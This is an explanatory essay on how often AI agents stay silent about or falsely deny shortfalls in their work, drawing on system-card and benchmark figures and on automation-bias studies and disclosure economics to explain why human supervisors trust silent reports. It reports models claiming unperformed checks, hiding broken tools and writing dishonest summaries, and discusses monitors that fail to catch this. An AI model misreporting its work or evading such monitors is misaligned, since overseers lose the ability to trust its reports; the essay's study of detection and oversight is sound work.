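AI companies publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The testers count how often the model doesn't mention this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

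Recall therefore rose from 22.2% to 98.4% between one model and its successor. If GPT-6 Astra had the same recall for every kind of shortfall, an estimated 30% chance of failure would fall to less than 1% when it reported no problems. The smaller models in the family improved less evenly. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Sol's failure rate at nearly a sixteenth of its predecessor's, and GPT-6 Luna's at about a third of its predecessor's.

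A second test in the card counts misleading statements in final reports on coding tasks, such as false claims to have checked something. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The testers chose tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in OpenAI's products, so the absolute rates would not apply to normal use.

OpenAI also simulated how GPT-6 Astra would behave on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of the tasks, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is encouraging, but this category includes other misbehaviour besides overclaimed success, such as sending data where it shouldn't go, and we can't calculate from these figures how often either model stays silent when its work has fallen short.

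In one Anthropic test, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the Claude Fable 5 system card.

Some honesty tests don't measure whether an agent reports its own failures. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as less honest under pressure than its recent models because it more often follows instructions to assert falsehoods. When nobody has told it to lie, an agent that does badly on that test could still admit that it skipped files.

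### Why the rates vary so much

Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of fewer than one in twenty failed coding sessions. But in OverclaimBench, agents running the same model didn't mention the gap in three out of four incomplete reviews. Other models also appear candid in one test but not in another. The table counts every Claude Fable 5 summary that wasn't dishonest as an admission.

| Model | Shortfall | Share admitted |
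|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Unread files | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Failing tests and unfinished features | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unread files | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Search tool not working | 22% |
| GPT-5 | Attached file lacks the answer | 25% |
| GPT-5 | Requested document doesn't exist | 100% |
| Mistral Small | Wrong number of items on a web page | 0% |
| Mistral Small | Login session lost | 90% |

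Part of the explanation is probably that some shortfalls leave a trace, such as an error message or the returning login page, and others don't. To notice that it never opened one of the files, the agent has to look back over a long job and compare what it did with what the user asked for.

The results from AppWorld fit this account. Advani found the highest rate of false success, 94.5%, in the Spotify tasks, which mostly involve looking things up. The lowest, 65.2%, was in the Amazon tasks, where the agent must place an order or make a payment. Runs in which the agent reported its failure often contained several attempts to place the same order, which suggests that the agent had met a refusal. False success was also more common on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). Perhaps easy tasks present fewer obstacles, so most of the failures that do occur give the agent no warning.

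But agents do not always report even a visible failure. GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed to mention that it had no working search, and the models that Guo and colleagues tested often said nothing about a tool that had plainly broken. Guo and colleagues say the transcripts often show the agent recognising the obstacle and then deciding to guess or use another source, so in those runs the agent had noticed the problem it did not report.

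Prescribing a format for the answer seems to make agents less likely to report failure. Three models left the failure unreported in 87.5% to 95% of runs when the task prescribed a format, and in 47.5% to 72.5% when it didn't. A template with headings for findings and recommendations may leave no natural place for "I couldn't open the file". In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Silence about the broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25%, but silence about a missing download tool fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%.

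Training is another likely cause, and its effects may be narrow. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI responded to false claims by its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still admitted only 6.4% of their gaps in OverclaimBench. A model could learn to say that a task is impossible without learning to say that it skipped a tedious part of a possible one. GPT-6 Astra's score on the broken search tool is therefore weak evidence of how it would report on unread files, which Smyth and colleagues did not test.

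In OverclaimBench, more capable models did not reliably do better within either the Claude or the GPT family. Longer reasoning does not guarantee accurate reports either. In the customer-service tests, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts. Advani read its reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

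The low rate of false success in telecom may also arise because the simulated customer in those tasks can check and change the phone's state, and so may catch a false claim of success before the closing message. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes and the domains differ in other ways.

### Can software tell the silent failures apart?

If recall is low, a supervisor could check the silent reports for signs of failure or have another model do it. Advani asked five language models to read the customer-service transcripts and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge's score was the probability that it found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the exact requirements of the task. The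 judges tended to rate a task as complete if the transcript contained confident closing phrases, whether or not the agent had completed it.

A simple statistical classifier that counts words and word pairs did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When each method could send 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. So the text contains clues, though confidence is a poor one. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were sound, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse. Agents could also learn to write in ways that evade it.

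Yang and colleagues had more success by checking each claim in a report against the transcript. Their FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra and a guide to the errors they had found in earlier reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. They measured these results against their own annotations, which they note may share errors with the detector.

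The method works only if the report contains a claim that the detector can check. If the agent lists three findings and says nothing about coverage, every claim in the report can be true even though the agent hasn't read most of the files. In OverclaimBench, 213 of the 622 silent reports on incomplete reviews neither mentioned the gap nor claimed full coverage.

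## Do people check less when a warning aid says nothing?

If the agent doesn't flag a shortfall and no detector catches it, someone has to find it by checking the work. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were studying whether people still check, because pilots, doctors and ships' officers have worked with automated warnings for decades. The most useful experiments compare people whose warning aid gives no warning of a problem with people who face the same problem without an aid. If the people with the aid find the problem less often, having it has made their own checking worse.

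### Omission, commission, reliance and compliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two kinds of error that this bias can cause. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when a writer overlooks "role-out" because the spelling checker didn't underline it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong warning or instruction when other information would have shown that it was wrong, as when a writer spoils a correct sentence because the checker underlined it.

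The word "because" matters in these definitions, since people also overlook spelling mistakes without a checker. A missed mistake doesn't show by itself that the checker's silence contributed to it, so the experiments need a comparison group with no aid.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting on a warning, from reliance, which means not acting because there is no warning. In an example from Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), people comply with a smoke detector when they leave the building because it goes off, and rely on it when they stay because it is quiet. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested that trust in a warning system might have these two separate dimensions.

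Reliance and compliance are both often sensible, but *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) links undue reliance to omission errors and undue compliance to commission errors. A supervisor who accepts a silent report is relying on the agent, and one who goes back to the files it flagged is complying. If an agent warns sparingly and misses many shortfalls, the supervisor has much more reason to act on its warnings than to rely on its silence.

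### A silent aid in a flight simulator

Skitka tested 80 students on a computer task modelled on flying an aircraft. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, students were supposed to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

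The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 is the figure that fits the other totals.)

The unaided students were probably less vigilant than their 3% miss rate suggests. They responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 events that the aid handled properly for the other students. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing one of the six critical events. But everyone was scored the same way, so the scoring can't explain why students with the aid missed so many more.

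Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, 2.3 fewer on the six that it failed to announce, and 3.9 fewer on the six where it gave a wrong instruction. The average loss per unannounced event was about three times the average gain per correctly announced one, but correct announcements were far more common.

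On average, the students guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. So overestimating the share of events it announced can't be the general explanation for what they missed.

In a second experiment, Skitka gave the aid to everyone and tried several ways of making them more careful. Some of the 144 students worked alone and others worked in pairs, where the second student helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Some were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

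None of this had a detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Learning about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59. Perhaps people find it easier to follow advice about checking when there is a message to check. The "Verify" prompt could not have helped much with omissions, because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

### Prescribing with and without alerts

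Missing a gauge in a student experiment harms nobody, and the event is over in seconds. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used a slower task closer to real work. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The researchers describe no time limit, and the students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen to find the error.

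Every student worked under three conditions. For some patients there were no alerts, and the students knew this. For others, an alert appeared when the student prescribed the unsafe medicine. For the rest, the alert system was on but showed no alert for the unsafe medicine.

| Condition | Scenarios in which the student missed the error |
|---|---|
| No alert system | 49.1% |
| Alert for the unsafe medicine | 8.3% |
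| Alert system on, but silent about the unsafe medicine | 77.8% |

The students therefore caught 51% of the errors when they knew they would get no alerts, and 22% when the system failed to warn them. Their instructions can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference.

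But the experiment didn't test silence alone. Whenever the system failed to warn about the unsafe medicine, it also gave a false alert about a safe one. The students left out the safe medicine in 64% of these scenarios, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. A student who had just dealt with one alert might well have thought the problem on this list was solved. The false alert may therefore have caused some of the rise in missed errors. The experiment can't show how much, because it had no condition in which the system missed the unsafe medicine without also giving a false alert.

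Supervisors of AI agents may face this mixture quite often, since a flag covers only the problem it describes. If a supervisor takes a flag to mean that the agent has already found what was wrong, they could be less likely to find any other problems.

Lyell and colleagues also varied how much information each scenario contained and interrupted the students during some of them. Neither had a significant effect on omission errors. The researchers caution that the longer scenarios were hardly more difficult than the shorter ones even without alerts, so the result is not good evidence that difficulty doesn't matter.

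### Are skilled people immune?

The medical students missed half of the errors with no alert system, so people who are better at a task might depend less on an aid. An experiment with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word 2003 tested this. The researchers divided 65 university students into high and low scorers on the verbal part of a standard admissions test, and asked them to correct a business letter. The checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake.

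With the checker off, the high scorers found many more of the five errors that it would have missed than the low scorers did. With it on, they left nearly twice as many of those errors in the letter and did no better than the low scorers. The low scorers gained most from the errors that the checker flagged, which they corrected about as well as the high scorers. So the checker evened out the two groups partly by helping the low scorers and partly by leading the high scorers to miss errors they would have found unaided. The groups were small, but the result suggests that skilled people have more to lose from a silent aid.

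Radiologists and other professional film readers are a harder test, since they look for subtle signs every day. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers from British screening centres the breast X-rays of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, with marks from software that shows where there might be a cancer. They chose cases on which the software would do badly. Of the 30 cancers, it had marked the right place in only 10, only other places in 11, and nothing in 9. The readers did so poorly that Alberdi and colleagues then showed the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the software.

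| Women's X-rays | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the cancers in X-rays with no marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray, but leaving them out changes little. The readers then called back 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

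The comparison is limited because the readers with and without the software were different people and were not randomly assigned. Those with the software also did worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, which silence can't explain. That difference was not statistically significant, but it might mean that these readers were generally more reluctant to call women back. If so, about nine of the 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers might have nothing to do with silence, leaving about 16 that silence could explain.

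The last row of the table shows a benefit of the same behaviour. Readers were more often right about healthy women when the software had marked nothing, so fewer of these women would have had needless tests.

The readers also had some reason to take an unmarked X-ray as a good sign. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, but the readers were not told this. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five had found its marks more useful. In the earlier trial, they read all 180 cases both with and without the software, and it made no significant difference to the readers' average accuracy. The harm appeared when the software's silence was much weaker evidence than the readers had learned to expect.

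### When the aid declares that all is well

An X-ray without marks is like an agent's report that mentions no problems. Agents often go further and write that the work is complete, which is like labeling the X-ray "Normal". *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such labels. Radiologists viewed the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a further scan. In the first session they had no aid. In the others, each image had the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. The radiologists believed that the labels came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them.

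Four patients with lung cancer got the label "Normal". Without the labels, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. With the labels, they missed 33.0% when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and 26.7% when they believed it would be deleted. In the last session, the program also drew a box around the suspicious area in each "Abnormal" image, and the radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers labeled "Normal".

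This design avoids the main weakness of the mammography study, because the same people read the same images with and without the aid. But the study is tiny. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who saw through the cover story, so each percentage is based on 20 readings. The session without labels also always came first, and the session with boxes always came last. The increase is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size and the apparent benefit of the boxes are very uncertain.

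The experiment also can't show whether an explicit "Normal" has more influence than saying nothing, because the program never left an image unlabelled. That comparison would be useful for agents, which sometimes state that there were no problems and sometimes just don't mention any.

In four of the experiments, the results allow a comparison on one scale, the share of problems that people caught by themselves.

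| Task | Caught with no aid | Caught when the aid gave no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | 97% | 59% |
| Prescribing | 51% | 22% |
| Mammograms without marks | 46% | 21% |
| Chest X-rays labelled "Normal" | 97% | 67% to 79% |

The fall is large both where people caught almost everything without the aid and where they caught only half. In all four rows, people still caught some problems when the aid was silent, so they were still checking, but less. The rows can't be fairly ranked against each other, because the tasks, the people and the accuracy of the aids differed.

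### Do people learn to distrust silence?

People ought to rely less on an aid's silence if the aid often misses problems. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, found that they do, at least under favourable conditions. In a simulation, 68 people had to keep drones from colliding, with an aid that warned of collisions. According to Yamani, one of the researchers, some versions of the aid were right only 70% of the time, and either missed too many collisions or raised too many false alarms.

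People relied less on the aid that tended to miss collisions and complied less with the aid that tended to raise false alarms. They were right to rely less on the first aid, because silence is weaker evidence when recall is lower. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts for both aids, so a survey about trust would not have shown that they treated the two differently.

But Jackson and colleagues deliberately made misses as noticeable as false alarms. In ordinary work, misses are usually less noticeable. People who act on a false alarm usually find out that nothing was wrong, but they may never learn of a failure the aid missed. Yamani also calls the error rate of about 30% unrealistically high. With fewer errors and most misses hidden, people would have much less to learn from. The experiment also doesn't seem to have included anyone without an aid, so it shows that people rely on some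 aids more than others, but not whether they still relied too much on the bad one.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had learned from plenty of experience with their navigation equipment to expect an alarm if something went wrong. On 10 June 1995, on the way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

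The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable that came loose from the ship's GPS antenna less than an hour after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading alone. It no longer allowed for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

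The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It compared the position from the GPS receiver with its own estimate and sounded if the two were more than 200 metres apart. The alarm had gone off during earlier interruptions of the GPS signal, a type of failure the officers knew about. This time the receiver was using the same speed and compass data as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed all the way to the shoal and the alarm couldn't detect the error. The NTSB concluded that the crew probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS, because the alarm never sounded.

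The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, and from then on its small screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to indicate that it had no valid satellite position. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them during their watches. In agent terms, the equipment flagged the problem where the people who needed to know didn't read it. A second alarm, for shallow water, might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero metres.

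The officers still plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master (the captain) required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error. The ship also carried an independent radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the place where the ship ran aground. Two officers testified that they occasionally compared the two systems, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately used one to verify the other.

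The master then asked the second officer whether he had seen a particular buoy that marked the shipping lane, and the officer falsely said that he had. The officer explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar hadn't picked up the buoy. The master testified that such reports were one of his reasons for not checking the position himself. The officer reported success because he relied on a silent alarm, and the master then relied on his report.

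The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, which also included poor training and the design of the equipment. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) questions how much blame the officers deserve, since research shows that people tend to rely on warning systems instead of manual checks. We can't tell how much the alarm's silence contributed, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without an alarm. But the accident does show that professionals responsible for a ship full of people can overlook contrary evidence for many hours, so low stakes in the laboratory probably don't fully explain the experimental results.

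### From warning aids to agents

The experiments counted the problems that people missed, but mostly did not record how carefully people looked. A reader who calls back fewer women with cancer may have searched the X-ray less carefully, or may have seen the suspicious spot and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Only the first is less checking in the ordinary sense, but either way the reader catches fewer problems, which is what matters to whoever depends on the work.

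A more important limit is that people in these experiments could also see everything the aids monitored. The students had the gauges in front of them, and the radiologists had the X-ray. A supervisor who receives a one-page security review has not seen the 100 source files behind it and has to open them before they can notice a problem. That extra effort could make silence more influential than it was in the experiments.

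The aids also didn't cause the problems they missed. The prescribing system didn't write the dangerous list of medicines, whereas an agent that skips a file also writes the report that doesn't mention skipping it. Supervisors might therefore discount an agent's report, as they might discount an employee's assessment of their own work. They might also find it more convincing than a blank screen, because it describes in detail what the agent did. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

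Problems were also unusually common in most of the tests. Half of the women in the mammography study had cancer, as did half of the patients in the chest X-ray study, and every list of medicines contained an error. People may search less carefully when most of the cases they see are fine, with or without an aid, so the gap could be smaller or larger in everyday work.

The condition with no aid is also a poor match for an agent that writes no report. In the experiments, people without an aid did the whole task themselves and knew that nobody else was looking for problems. A supervisor whose agent wrote no report would still receive finished work, and might check it as carefully as those people did or accept it because it looked complete. An experiment on agents would need a group of supervisors who received the same work without any report on how it went, and none of these experiments had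 one.

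## Why do people read silence as good news?

People catch fewer problems when a warning aid stays silent. Several explanations fit this finding, and they call for different remedies. A supervisor may overrate the agent and need better figures on its reliability, or may have forty reports to read by evening and need more time.

### Too much trust in the aid

The usual explanation is complacency, meaning roughly that people stop looking because they trust the aid too much. Alberdi and colleagues found no agreement among researchers on what complacency is or how to measure it. Most definitions combine contentment, unawareness of danger and a failure to examine the raw data carefully enough. A complacent supervisor would read the one-page brief on the billing service, feel that the agent was handling the matter well and not open the folder. They would probably also underestimate how often the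 agent fails to report a gap.

The students in Skitka's study don't fit this picture well. They thought the aid missed about three times as many events as it did, yet they still overlooked many of the events it didn't announce. All of them remembered afterwards that the gauges were always right. Three of the 40 called the aid completely reliable, but even those three estimated that it had failed to announce some events.

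This result doesn't rule out overtrust. A minority may have rated the aid too highly and accounted for many of the misses without raising the average rating much. People may also know that an aid is fallible when they fill in a questionnaire, but not act on that knowledge while busy with a joystick. But if complacency doesn't depend on what people believe about the aid, nothing they say about it can count as evidence against the explanation.

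The mammography research raises the same difficulty, because Alberdi and colleagues report that the software led readers into errors even when they said they mistrusted it. They suggest that the mere presence of a tool can lead people to hand over responsibility, much as people work less hard when others share the task. They also found signs that readers relied on the software for hard-to-detect cancers, where they had little other evidence. A supervisor who can't follow a mathematical proof might accept a silent report on it for the same reason, even without much trust in the agent.

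Moray, whose objection Alberdi and colleagues report, dislikes the word complacency because it blames the operator when the fault often lies in the tool.

### Saving effort

Wickens and Dixon, as Alberdi and colleagues summarise them, think that operators often know an aid is unreliable but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other tasks, especially when they are busy. A supervisor who works this way would deal with the flagged reports first and skim the silent ones, while admitting that some of the ones they skim are probably wrong.

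This is a reasonable policy if the supervisor cuts checking only as much as the agent's silence justifies. Silence from an agent with 95% recall can justify a large cut, but 20% recall justifies almost none. The effort-saving account therefore doesn't excuse every missed shortfall. It predicts that people will rely less on silence when it is weaker evidence, as the drone operators did with the aid that missed more collisions.

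Skitka's students had to keep their symbol on the moving target throughout, so any effort the aid saved could have gone into tracking. But students with the aid did not track significantly better than those without it, and the two groups rated the experiment as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough attention to improve tracking.

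That counts against the account but doesn't refute it. Eighty students are too few to rule out a small improvement, and the students with the aid also had to read its messages, which takes attention. The prescribing experiment also counts against the account, because interrupting the medical students didn't significantly increase their omission errors, and they seem to have had no time limit. They may still have wanted to finish, though. People save effort when they are bored as well as when they are busy, and neither experiment measured that.

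### A shorter search or a higher threshold

Whatever their motive, people miss more problems only if something changes in how they examine the work. Alberdi and colleagues drew a diagram of possible causes, which they call incomplete, and traced the extra misses to a few such changes.

One reason is that people stop searching before they have looked at all the evidence. The supervisor, for example, never opens the file that stores full card numbers.

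When the agent hasn't flagged a problem, people who find evidence of one also want it to be stronger before they act. The supervisor opens the file, notices a field that might hold full card numbers, and decides that the agent would have mentioned it if it mattered.

A person can also take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing is wrong and reverse a decision they had already made. The instructions for the mammography software required readers who had decided to call a woman back to stick to that decision even if the software marked nothing.

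Limited capacity can also raise people's threshold for acting on unflagged cases, even if they don't trust the flags. A screening programme can call back only so many women, and marks on X-rays will lead readers to call back some whom they would otherwise have cleared. To keep the total down, readers need stronger grounds for calling back the rest. Suppose a supervisor has time to redo ten jobs a week and would normally pick the ten that look worst. If the agent flags six others and the supervisor redoes those, they have time for only four of their own picks. They then accept the job that looked fifth worst, which they would have redone if the agent had flagged nothing. The overall result may well be better if the agent's flags are right more often than the supervisor's suspicions.

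The mammography results allow a rough estimate of how much a higher threshold for calling women back and a shorter search each contributed. Among women whose X-rays the software left unmarked, readers working without it called back 46% of those with cancer and 12% of those who were healthy. Readers using it called back 21% and 6%. Suppose readers call back every woman whose X-ray arouses suspicion above some threshold, and that suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, equally wide but centred higher for women with cancer. Raising the threshold until readers call back only 6% of the healthy women would then lower the share of women with cancer called back from 46% to about 32%. The other 11 percentage points of the drop to 21% would have to come from readers telling the two groups apart less well, which a shorter search would cause.

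So both changes may have contributed. But the estimate is crude, because it is based on nine cancers and two groups of readers who may have differed in skill.

The distinction affects which remedy will work. Requiring supervisors to open a sample of files would lengthen the search, but it wouldn't help a supervisor who opens the right file and explains the problem away. Alberdi and colleagues make a similar point about requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see any marks. This may achieve little if the main cause is a raised threshold, and the extra step could shorten the search by putting readers under more time pressure.

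Prompts can also shorten people's searches by taking up their time, even if they infer nothing from the absence of a prompt. Radiologists want to explain why each mark is there, and explaining false ones takes time. An agent that raises many false alarms could likewise take up time its supervisor would have spent checking the unflagged files. Something like this may have happened in the prescribing experiment, where every time the system failed to flag an unsafe medicine, it also gave a false alert about a safe one.

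### What a reader should infer from silence

Someone reporting on their own work, unlike a smoke detector, usually has a stake in what people conclude from their silence. Economists have long studied what readers should infer when such a person leaves something out.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, argued that a rational reader should take silence as bad news. Suppose an agent has covered 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the folder, each with equal probability. It knows the figure and can either attach a log that proves it or say nothing. It can't fake the log, and it does whatever makes its supervisor think best of the work. If it always said nothing, the supervisor would assume the average, 60%, so an agent that had covered 80% or 100% would do better to attach the log. Silence would then come only from agents at 60% or below, whose average is 40%, so an agent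 at 60% would attach its log too. That leaves an average of 30%, and now an agent at 40% gains by attaching its log. Only an agent at 20% has no reason to, so the supervisor should read silence as 20%.

Economists call this unravelling. It requires claims that can be proved, but an agent that skipped 46 of 221 files can still write "I covered all 221 files". It also requires readers who are sceptical of silence. If supervisors take silence to mean average work, agents with below-average work do best to stay silent.

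Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that even a rational reader shouldn't assume the worst from silence if the sender may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that half the time an agent has no log to attach, however good its work was. The silent agents are then all those without logs, whose coverage averages 60%, and those whose logs show 20% or 40%. Their average coverage is about 51%. An agent at 60% still gains by attaching its log, but an agent at 40% now does better to stay silent. Silence is mildly bad news because 51% is below the overall average of 60%, and the agents with the worst coverage benefit because the reader can't tell them from agents that had no log.

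An agent that hasn't noticed its error is like Dye's uninformed sender. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, 300 of them with a shortfall, and raises no false alarms. It notices 180 of the shortfalls but flags only 60. Its silent reports then cover 700 sound runs, 120 shortfalls it never noticed and 120 it noticed but left out. The chance that a silent run has a shortfall is 240 in 940, or 25.5%. If the agent flagged everything it noticed, the chance would fall to 14.6%, and it could fall no further unless the agent noticed more shortfalls. If it flagged nothing, the chance would be 30%, the same as before the report. A supervisor who suspects the agent of leaving out every shortfall it notices should therefore ignore its silence rather than take it as a sign that the run failed.

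How suspicious a supervisor should be of an agent's silence depends on what went wrong. An agent that opened only 41 of 100 files has a record of which ones it opened, so a supervisor can ask for the list and reasonably assume the worst if the agent doesn't provide it. An agent that mistook a faulty proof for a sound one doesn't know it has an error to disclose, so suspicion about its motives won't reveal the mistake.

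### Readers who trust silence too much

Real readers are less sceptical of silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

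The players in the experiment also reported their beliefs. Receivers acted largely in line with their beliefs, which were too generous, so the mistake was at least partly one of reasoning. That is hard to explain by a shortened search or scarce attention. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. They benefited from withholding bad news because receivers were trusting.

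But the players knew that the other side had something to disclose. Supervisors may not know this, since they can't be sure that an agent noticed its shortfall. They also rarely get the repeated feedback that would have made receivers more sceptical.

### When some items carry warnings

The disclosure experiment concerns silence about a single fact, but an agent's report often flags some problems and omits others. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar situation in fake news by testing whether warnings on some false headlines make people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings.

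They first showed that a reader who follows Bayes' rule would respond this way. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and mark every false one they find. Of 100 headlines, 25 then carry a warning. The other 75 are 50 true headlines and 25 false ones that nobody has checked, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 50% to 67%. This is the same calculation as the supervisor's, with the fact-checkers' coverage in place of reporting recall.

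In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, and the others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These shifts are tiny, although Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people overlooked or misunderstood the warning.

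In the second experiment, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. The instructions said that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw a prominent red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
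|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When researchers used only "FALSE" stamps, people were 6.4 percentage points more willing to share unstamped false headlines. When the researchers added "TRUE" stamps, a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline, and the effect disappeared and slightly reversed.

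In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, so it was reasonable to treat a missing stamp as a good sign. The false ones benefited because they looked the same as the true ones. Still, many participants read more into the missing stamp than it meant. The instructions told them that unstamped headlines could be either unchecked or checked and found true. Afterwards, 38.3% said the unstamped headlines had been verified, and only 6.3% wrote that they could be either. In the group with both stamps, 16.0% thought unstamped headlines had been verified.

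A supervisor who reads a security review with two flagged files may likewise conclude that the agent has checked and cleared the other 98. The flags encourage this conclusion because they show that the agent looked for problems and reported some. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a trial of a browser tool that uses a language model to highlight fallacies in online comments. One of the 18 users worried that people might assume the text without highlights was fine, though this is one person's concern and not a measurement of how people read the tool's output.

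The effect appeared in both of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, which used different warnings and questions. However, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes the findings on warnings attached to individual items as conflicting, with some experiments finding no effect and others finding that the warnings backfired. It also mentions an experiment on headlines about Donald Trump in which corrections of specific false headlines had no adverse effects. Readers who ignore a warning have little reason to draw conclusions from its absence, so the implied truth effect probably depends on how noticeable and credible the warnings are.

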